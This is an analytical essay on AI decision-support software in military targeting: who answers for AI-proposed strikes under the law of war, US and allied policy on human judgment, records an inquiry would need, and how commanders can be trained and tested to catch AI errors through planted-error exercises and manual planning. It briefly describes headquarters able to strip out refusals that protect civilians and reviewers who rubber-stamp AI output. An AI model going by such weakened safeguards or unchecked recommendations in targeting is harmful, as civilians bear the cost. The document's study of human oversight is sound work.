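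Software can also refuse, perhaps more consistently than a frightened lieutenant. A program can block every strike on a listed hospital, however angry its user gets. But it blocks only what its designers foresaw, and somebody controls the settings. The officer with the basement agents says he has not yet run a newer model because of the refusals that companies build in. His reason is understandable for cyber work, where such refusals may stop legitimate tasks. But a headquarters that can remove those refusals can also remove the ones that protect civilians. The limits would be more reliable if changing them required approval from someone outside the commander's chain of command.

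Another reply is that many people in the chain know too little to refuse. A gun crew that receives coordinates for a target 20 kilometres away doesn't know whether a launcher or a school is there, and neither does an officer who retypes them. A headquarters could therefore automate a lot of routine work without losing anyone likely to refuse, but removing its only legal adviser might remove the best chance of a refusal. This is a further reason to keep the people who can challenge information, provided they see the evidence and can stop a strike without the commander's permission.

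That reply doesn't work for an order to fire on a crowd of protesters. Everyone present can see who the targets are, and a government that needs thousands of soldiers for the job has to worry about how many will refuse. If a dozen operators could do it with armed drones, it would need to find only a dozen willing people.

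## Who is responsible for a decision that AI proposed?

When fewer people handle each strike, each of them bears more responsibility. Suppose a colonel approves a strike on a vehicle beside a barn because the software labelled it a rocket launcher. The vehicle is actually a grain truck, and the shells kill three people in a nearby farmhouse. An inquiry would have to determine whether the attack broke the law of war, whether anyone committed a crime, and whether anyone neglected a military duty.

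Criminal and disciplinary responsibility for a decision can differ. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military concluded that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

### What a commander has to check

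Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

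When Britain ratified the treaty, it said that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, both military and humanitarian. An inquiry should therefore judge the colonel by what a reasonable commander would have done in her place, not by what it learned afterwards. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described such a person as reasonably well informed and making reasonable use of the available information. Being misinformed isn't a sufficient defence if the colonel ignored a better source.

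Waiting for another drone pass may not have been feasible if the supposed launcher could have fired on the ford within minutes, but it almost certainly was if the launcher had been there since the previous day. Investigators would also ask what the commander had learned about the software, such as whether anyone had tested its confidence scores on barns in winter. The law sets no percentage above which a commander may attack, so a score of 0.82 doesn't determine whether the attack was lawful.

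Commanders may rely on other people's work within limits. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal recommended against pursuing the aircrew or senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information. A commander who relied on tested software with no known fault could make a similar argument. That argument would be much weaker if the software had already mistaken three grain trucks for launchers that week.

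Better software can also make the duty more demanding. If a program can compare a target with public maps in a few seconds, a commander who skips that check can't easily claim it was impracticable.

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, has published a scenario in which an ally's software recommends a target at 2:47 in the morning with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for legal advice, and has never met the analysts who spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. Australian law binds them even when an ally built the software, but according to the article, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet settle how to apply the law to such a recommendation, so officers have to invent a procedure on the spot.

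### When the review is too hurried

In the earlier example, eight reviewers quickly checked 1,000 recommendations and let 35 of the 50 errors through. If they refused no sound recommendations, 985 strikes would go ahead, each with a 96% chance of being right. The division commander might be able to defend any one of those strikes as based on a reasonable belief, but he would also know that about 35 attacks a day would hit the wrong thing.

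Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. This wording supports judging a commander on how he organised the review of AI recommendations as well as on what he knew about each target. He would have to explain why he didn't add reviewers, drop the least urgent targets or wait a day. A deadline he chose himself is a poor explanation, though an enemy attack may be a good one.

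Criminal law is less suited to this kind of fault. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for unlawful attacks on civilians, which could cover a commander who knew how many errors were getting through and didn't care. American military law has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, which covers neglect. None of these rules sets in advance how many minutes a commander's review should take.

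Supervision by exception moves the decision earlier. When the guns fire into the woods under the colonel's standing rule, she probably decided on the attack, in the sense of Article 57, when she set that rule. She also had to take precautions then, including providing a way to suspend the rule if refugees moved into the woods.

### Software is not a subordinate

Officers often use "command responsibility" to mean that a commander answers for everything the unit does. In international criminal law, the term refers more narrowly to a commander's responsibility for crimes by subordinates. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, commanders are not excused if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do what they could to prevent or punish it. Article 87 also requires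 commanders to make sure that their subordinates know the rules.

A program can't commit a crime, so a commander can't be guilty of failing to stop it from committing one. But the doctrine of command responsibility still applies to the people who use the program. Suppose an analyst approves the names it proposes without opening the files, although he knows that many of the people listed are civilians. If his conduct is criminal, a commander who saw how short his reviews were and did nothing could be guilty as well. If he made an honest mistake, he committed no crime, so the commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent one.

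This can leave a wrongful attack without a guilty person, but the protocol also makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the state may owe compensation. That may be the more useful rule for the family in the farmhouse, provided the state admits what happened.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The best-known American policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If they can't finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or get an operator's input. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval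 from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

The directive doesn't fix a level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguities. American officials told a UN meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" was meant to be flexible, since different weapons and settings need different kinds of human involvement. That flexibility makes sense when comparing a missile interceptor with a drone that hunts vehicles, but the colonel can't tell from it whether 20 seconds per target is enough.

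Most of her software falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a program that lists the vehicle by the barn or drafts the river crossing. Software inside a weapon, such as a gun's targeting computer, may count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, that category roughly matches weapons with a human in the loop. These weapons don't need the senior officials' approval, so an officer's click on "approve" can keep a strike that AI proposed out of the strictest review.

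Softer guidance applies to the rest. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets or improving tactical decisions. Officials on four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

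### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. Public accounts don't make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide.

The memorandum also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but that sentence concerns civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance, not mistaken strikes. Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. The guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. It had also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The report on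 the Chinese ship carried no such warning. Trump ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, which may restore some of these rules.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes a revision of targeting doctrine approved in April that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Commanders would then supervise by exception. The revised doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

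Congress is considering firmer rules in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. A Senate committee's version would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators would need a way to intervene and take manual control, and the systems would have to record target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses. How much this would change for the colonel depends on whether the final definitions cover software that only recommends. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House version leaves more to the Pentagon but includes a programme for reporting AI incidents.

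The House passed its bill in July, but the full Senate has not taken up its own. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't finish. The provisions could still return in the next Congress, since Democrats will control both chambers and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate text largely draws on, is in line to chair the committee.

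### Britain, the Red Cross and the international meetings

Britain's main directive on military AI, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout the defence ministry, not just to weapons. As The Cove summarises it, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility. "Appropriate" is no more precise in British usage than in American. But the directive's wider scope is an advantage, because a British officer can't escape the policy by pointing out that the software only made a recommendation.

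The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the others. For decision support, its experts accept AI as an aid but insist that people make the legal judgments themselves. The colonel could let a program estimate how many people are in the farmhouse, but she would have to decide whether the harm was excessive. This is the clearest of the positions, although she can formally satisfy it by adopting the program's estimate without question.

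Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that the focus on weapons in international talks has overshadowed other uses of AI that may have more influence. They also object to the word "support", because decision support software can weaken a person's role as well as strengthen it. The main UN group discusses lethal autonomous weapons, so even a treaty from it might not change how the colonel receives her targets.

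At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed principles that included human responsibility and clear chains of command, according to Reuters. The United States and China did not endorse them. The principles are voluntary, so they add little to what the law already requires of a commander.

### Nuclear weapons

The commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer, but they do not all explicitly cover decision support. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers the intelligence that reaches a president as well as the order to launch. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not mention the information used to make it.

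In June 2026, Trump rescinded Biden's guidance on AI, which had repeated the broader promise. Other policies and the classified annex may contain the same rule, so American nuclear practice may not have changed. The Senate committee would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it did not adopt a separate proposal, described by Liang, to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

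### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, she argues, the nearest person may take the blame and so protect the system, even if that person had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on them, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

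An officer who approves targets is in a similar position. She didn't choose the training data, set the pace or build the database, but her name is on the approval. Her superiors can say that a human made the decision, and the supplier can say that it wasn't responsible for the data, as Palantir did after Minab. Contracts may add to the pressure on her. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which leaves the user to decide what is lawful.

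The opposing view, which supports the Army's rule against delegating responsibility, is that dividing it would be worse. If the colonel could blame the software, she would have less reason to test it, question it or switch it off. An officer who knows she will answer for every strike will demand better evidence, and soldiers and civilians will know whom to hold to account.

A naval accident gives some support to both views. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which touch-screen console controlled the steering and engines. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Civilian investigators later faulted the Navy's oversight and training and criticised the design of the controls. The captain had been fully responsible for his ship before the collision, but the Navy decided to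 bring back physical throttles only after investigators looked beyond him.

Responsibility gives people a reason to demand safe systems only if they have the power to obtain them. A theatre commander can refuse a program or insist on a test, and a colonel can lengthen reviews or stop using the program in her sector. A captain on the night shift may only be able to refuse individual targets, and refusing many may damage his career, so holding him solely responsible would do little to improve the software.

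Blaming others doesn't require excusing the colonel, however, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. If she skipped an available check, she should answer for that. The general should answer for setting an impossible pace, the officials for fielding an untested program, and a supplier for any fault it concealed. The colonel can remain responsible for the whole strike within her command, as military tradition demands, while an inquiry also examines the others.

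### What an inquiry would need to know

Investigators can look beyond the nearest person only if they can reconstruct what everyone saw and did. For the strike by the barn, they would need at least the following:

| Record | What to keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The drone frame, the age and source of each entry, the model's version and its score | Whether the label was wrong from the start |
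| Options | Those on the colonel's screen, and those the program ranked lower or removed, with the rule it applied | Whether she ever saw a smaller weapon or a later hour |
| Time | When each reviewer opened and closed the file, and how many others they handled that hour | Whether anyone could have checked properly |
| Reasons | A sentence from the colonel at the time, any warnings, and who dismissed them | What she knew and chose to accept |

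The Senate committee's "data and logic" would cover much of the first row and perhaps part of the second. Time and human reasons matter just as much, because they show whether one careless officer was at fault or a whole shift that had 72 seconds per target.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the staff should save the original answer as well as the prompt. Investigators would also need the raw footage, because the program that analyzes it doesn't record what it failed to detect.

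The Cove suggests a few procedures that would create such records as part of the work. Before a strike, an operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each. The legal officer would ask five questions, including "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" The answer would identify the check that the commander knew was missing. Afterwards, the unit would file a review naming the model and the evidence used to verify the target, so that headquarters could look for patterns across many strikes.

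Reviewers can follow such routines without considering the recommendations. If they paste the same sentence into 900 approvals, the log will show little more than compliance, and a file that stayed open for ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it. Writing reasons also takes time. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 recommendations would take more than eight of the 80 hours the eight reviewers have between them, so a headquarters should automate the rest of the log and might ask for written reasons only for strikes near civilians.

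Someone outside the colonel's chain of command should hold a copy. Otherwise, the officers who set the pace or made the purchases that contributed to the error can decide who sees the evidence, as the delayed Minab report suggests. An independent copy would also protect a careful commander by showing that she asked for another drone pass and that her superiors refused.

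## How should commanders be trained and tested to supervise AI?

A log showing that the colonel asked for another drone pass would help her at an inquiry, but she will ask for one only if she doubts what the first one showed. Officers have mostly learned to doubt evidence by collecting and assessing it themselves, and AI is now taking over much of that work. Engineers ran into the same problem in automated factories more than forty years ago.

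### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who automate an industrial plant hand what they can to a computer and leave the operators to watch it and take over when it fails. Both jobs depend on skills that the operators used to maintain by running the plant.

The skills needed to run a plant fade without practice, so an expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost his expertise. He also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Theoretical teaching doesn't solve this, because people remember what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

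Operators who ran a plant by hand also knew its current state. They might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. If the colonel has only been approving recommendations and her software fails halfway through the river crossing, she can still read the battalions' positions off a map, but she may not have worked out what to do if the ford floods.

If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, nobody can check its work in real time. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

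She also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, while later generations would not have that experience. Today's colonels are like that first generation because they learned to plan before language models existed. A trial that shows them supervising AI well is therefore weak evidence that the officers who replace them will do the same.

Armies are better placed than factories to teach skills that people rarely use for real. Most officers spend most of their careers at peace, so armies already rely on exercises to teach such skills.

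### Evidence that skills fade

The best recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before their hospitals introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

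The study covered 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, The Decoder reports. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted it, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance on AI, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop. They also studied only one AI system.

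The closest military equivalent is an analyst searching drone footage for a launcher. The study is much weaker evidence about choosing a crossing site, which involves more than spotting something on a screen. It also can't show what happens to people who never learned the unaided skill, and it doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since the AI may have found more adenomas than the doctors alone. A hospital could accept some loss of unaided skill if its software nearly always worked, but an army has less reason to, because an enemy will try to jam or deceive the software.

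Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated advice. When the advice was wrong, these crews followed it more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding. A headquarters using AI could similarly lose the discussions in which officers catch mistakes, even if each officer stayed as skilled as before.

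People may also stop using skills they still have. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports a study from the Wharton business school in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the output. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". This habit is probably easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

So far there are mostly warnings that military staffs may lose skills by relying on AI. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) expect officers to cross-check less if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". Some of Maven's users seem to have believed this before the Minab strike, but that doesn't show that their skills had declined.

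### What a supervisor has to be able to do

A supervisor needs to know where a particular system fails. In May 2025 the US Army War College used Donovan, Scale AI's planning software, in a week-long wargame and found that it could not calculate or work with maps. Military Strategy Magazine describes trials with Army staff officers in which language models had the same weaknesses and unreliable long-term memory. An officer who knew this would recalculate the march times but might accept a summary of the division's order after a quick look.

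Findings about AI models' weaknesses go out of date as developers release new models or connect old ones to a calculator, so officers need a way to find weaknesses themselves. They could keep twenty problems with known answers and give them to the model again after every update.

Commanders also have to question the data. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) gives them questions to ask about a system's scope, its data and how people understand its output. For example, a program that learned to recognise flooded buildings from pictures of Houston may fail in Germany. If one sensor sends far more reports than the others, both people and software may rely on it too heavily. A commander could ask how old the evidence is and how many independent sources it comes from.

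Writing limits for a machine takes practice as well. The colonel's rule let guns fire on launchers more than 500 metres from a building. A refugee camp of tents has no buildings, so the rule would allow an attack on a launcher beside it. A gunner who could see the camp would probably stop, but a program would stop only if the rule mentioned tents or used a broader definition. In training, one group of officers could write such rules while another looked for cases where following them would be disastrous.

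Officers can practise deciding which AI recommendations to review. An instructor gives them 1,000 recommendations and 80 hours of reviewers' time, asks them to divide the hours among the recommendations, and then shows them which ones contained errors.

### What armed forces teach now

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which urges states to train people to understand what military AI systems can and can't do. Kahn and colleagues note that the declaration specifically mentions automation bias. The declaration leaves the content of the training to each country.

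The US Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, ran one of the few comparisons of mission analysis with and without AI that have published figures. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that 14 students analysed a mission by the usual methods in about five hours. Two others built a set of AI agents and produced a parallel briefing in two hours, which took four person-hours compared with roughly 70 for the larger group.

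The instructor and student who wrote the article rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The agents could describe a map but couldn't draw it. They also left out risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the students' instructions. But the article judged the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students' own.

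This was a single trial without independent scoring, and it measured the briefings rather than what the students learned. The college could have asked both groups afterwards to explain the enemy's options or to adapt the plan to a collapsed bridge. If the pair with AI did as well as the other 14, there would be much less reason to worry that using AI weakens understanding.

According to War on the Rocks, faculty members gave an AI tool to students in a joint-planning course and found that the students used it mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis, which is when a staff gets to know the problem. The few who kept using it in later steps said they got better answers, but they may simply have been the most motivated students.

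A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried a different approach during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its staff officers report through the Modern War Institute that the staff first talked through the plan, and AI then turned a transcript of the discussion into a draft order in thirty minutes. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The software saved the officers typing and formatting, but they still had to devise the plan and argue about it.

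West Point introduces all its cadets to AI. In Kahn and colleagues' study, 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.3% of the public three years earlier. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the cadets' better results may reflect whom West Point admits as well as what it teaches. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the American military.

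The US Army has created a specialty for AI officers. These officers can test a program and explain its weaknesses, but the commander still has to decide whether to act on its advice.

### CSET's recommendations

CSET wants commanders to set rules for when, where and in what circumstances to use each system, and to stop using it when conditions change. It compares this with the Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that can defend a ship automatically, though crews switch it to automatic mode only under strict conditions.

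Anyone who operates decision-support software would need classroom and on-the-job training. For systems involved in lethal decisions, CSET suggests that operators take rigorous examinations before the unit's commander formally qualifies each of them for a particular role. The whole unit would also need to be recertified often, because software, staff and surroundings all change. An officer responsible for AI safety would record mistakes and add them to a central collection, much as safety officers report accidents.

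Qualifying people for a role is sensible because rank is a poor guide to who can use a tool safely. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. A general might lack the background knowledge to notice what the summary omits or invents. That suggests testing commanders too. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* lists them among the people who need training.

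CSET doesn't set a pass mark for the examinations, but the most useful score would be how many mistakes an officer catches.

### An exercise with planted errors

Suppose trainers prepare 600 recommendations whose correct answers they know, and 60 of them are wrong. The errors should resemble real ones, such as an outdated record, a weapon unsuited to the weather, two reports that come from the same source, or a plan that runs out of fuel. Three invented review teams of eight people get these results:

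| Team | Errors caught (of 60) | Sound advice refused (of 540) | Time per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (75%) | 27 (5%) | 5 minutes |
| B | 57 (95%) | 216 (40%) | 5 minutes |
| C | 51 (85%) | 27 (5%) | 12 minutes |

Team B catches the most errors, but it rejects so much sound advice that the software is of little use to it. Team C reviews better than team A, but more slowly. If each team has 80 hours of reviewing time in a day, team A can finish all 600 recommendations, while team C can finish only 400. Those 400 would contain about 40 errors, of which team C would catch 34. Team C is therefore better only if the commander holds back the other 200 recommendations until somebody has reviewed them.

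The scores are also imprecise. Catching 45 errors out of 60 gives a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The difference of six errors between teams A and C could easily be luck.

Catching all 60 planted errors in a test doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 5%, because a team with that long-run miss rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a miss rate above 1% with similar confidence, a team would have to catch about 300 planted errors without missing any.

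These calculations treat each error as a separate test, so the uncertainty grows if one tired reviewer handles many of them. It also grows when trainers look at each kind of error separately. If the 60 errors include ten of each of six kinds, a team that catches all ten outdated records could still miss about a quarter of such records in the long run. A headquarters would need to repeat the exercise and combine the results to learn which errors it tends to miss.

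An exercise will overstate how well reviewers catch errors if they know it contains some. They will look for them, especially if one recommendation in ten is wrong. In a headquarters, the figure might be one in a hundred, and days might pass without anyone finding a mistake. The exercise also takes place in daylight, with rested officers and no commander asking why the list isn't ready.

Lowering the error rate makes the exercise more realistic but much longer. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, the exercise needs 6,000 recommendations to include 60 errors. Team A would need 500 person-hours to review them, which is more than six days for eight people working ten hours a day. It would take less time to tell staff that planted errors may appear in any training during the next three months, and then hide a few in exercises that seem to be about something else.

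Hay recommends experiments at the Army's combat training centres that vary fatigue, stress, tempo and how the software presents its advice, for example as a confidence score, a ranked list or a colour. If a team catches 75% of errors on the first morning and 40% on the third night, the commander should plan around the 40% rate.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. But according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog, researchers in a more recent civilian experiment made half of an AI's answers wrong, and people still followed the wrong ones 80% of the time. Access to the AI also made them more confident. A high error rate may therefore reduce trust only if people find out about it. Trainers should reveal every planted error afterwards and report the software's own mistakes separately, so that the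 staff learns how reliable the software is.

Trainers should keep planted errors out of live targeting, because a false target that nobody caught would reach a gun crew. They can plant the errors in a copy of an old target list instead.

As commander, the colonel has to notice when the system as a whole has begun to fail, while catching individual errors is mostly the reviewers' job. To test whether she notices, trainers could introduce one fault halfway through an exercise, such as a program that stops taking cloud into account, and count how many bad recommendations go through before she suspends the system.

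Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of these errors, and somebody has to see three refusals before recognising a pattern. If one officer collects all the refusals, the third will come after ten errors on average, seven of which will have passed. If the eight reviewers don't compare notes, it will take nearly 30 errors on average before one of them has caught three, and about 20 will have passed. The headquarters can prevent most of these extra errors from passing by keeping a shared list of refusals, even if no reviewer gets better at spotting errors.

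The main weakness of exercises with planted errors is that trainers can plant only errors they have thought of. Bainbridge made the same point about simulators, and concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For a commander, that might mean practising what to do when the staff suspects a fault but can't explain it, including how to slow down, which decisions to postpone and whom to ask.

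### Where experienced officers will come from

A smaller headquarters needs people who can challenge software, and armies have traditionally trained them by giving captains years of staff work. A captain who writes twenty estimates of enemy strength and sees how wrong they were becomes a major who can recognise a bad estimate. If AI writes the estimates, the army may have enough of these majors for several years and then run short. Brigade commanders usually have about two decades of service, so an army can't quickly replace the experience its lieutenants missed.

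Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, worries that undergraduates who rely heavily on generative AI will become officers with weaker critical thinking.

In the staff-college article's more optimistic view, AI frees officers from routine writing and gives them more time for creative and ethical questions. Some staff work does teach very little. But the 14 students spent about four and a half hours on analysis and only half an hour making slides, so most of the time AI could save them was spent thinking about the mission. Whether saving that time helps officers depends on what they do with it, and they won't have any extra time if the army uses the savings to cut posts.

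**Manual planning periods** give junior officers the most complete practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. A brigade could have its captains prepare one plan in five without AI, choosing plans that aren't urgent, and then compare the result with the software's version. People need feedback to learn, and it should include what happened in the exercise, not just whether the two plans agree. Manual planning is slower, and a busy commander will be tempted to cancel it. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

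**Exercises with the network cut** prepare a staff for jamming and show who depends on the software. Hay compares them to practising with a map and compass in case GPS fails. They work best when the cut comes in the middle of a battle, since a staff that starts without AI has time to work out the situation for itself. The October article in War on the Rocks warns that data may also go bad while the software keeps running. Cutting the network doesn't teach a staff to notice that, because a blank screen is obvious to everyone.

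**Independent estimates** are better preparation for that kind of failure. Before opening the AI's answer, an intelligence officer writes down what the enemy will probably do, what evidence supports this and what would change her mind. She can do this every day in perhaps ten minutes, and it leaves a record of how often she and the software were right. The brigade at Fort Polk did something similar by talking through its plan before AI wrote the order.

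Making an estimate before seeing the AI's recommendation also has drawbacks. People may cling to their own answer even when the AI's is better. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. A headquarters should therefore require independent estimates for decisions where a mistake would be grave, such as a strike near houses, but not for less serious ones, such as fuel deliveries.

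The three methods meet different needs, so an army could reasonably use each at a different stage of an officer's career. Lieutenants and captains would do much of their early planning by hand, since they have the most to learn from it. Majors would write independent estimates as part of their normal work. Colonels and their staffs would lose the network at least once in every large exercise.

To find out whether this is enough, an army could test people without the software, as the Polish researchers did. Captains could solve a similar planning problem by hand every year, with outside officers scoring the plans. A decline would then show up long before those captains commanded brigades. The tests would have to start soon, while captains who learned to plan without AI can still provide a baseline.
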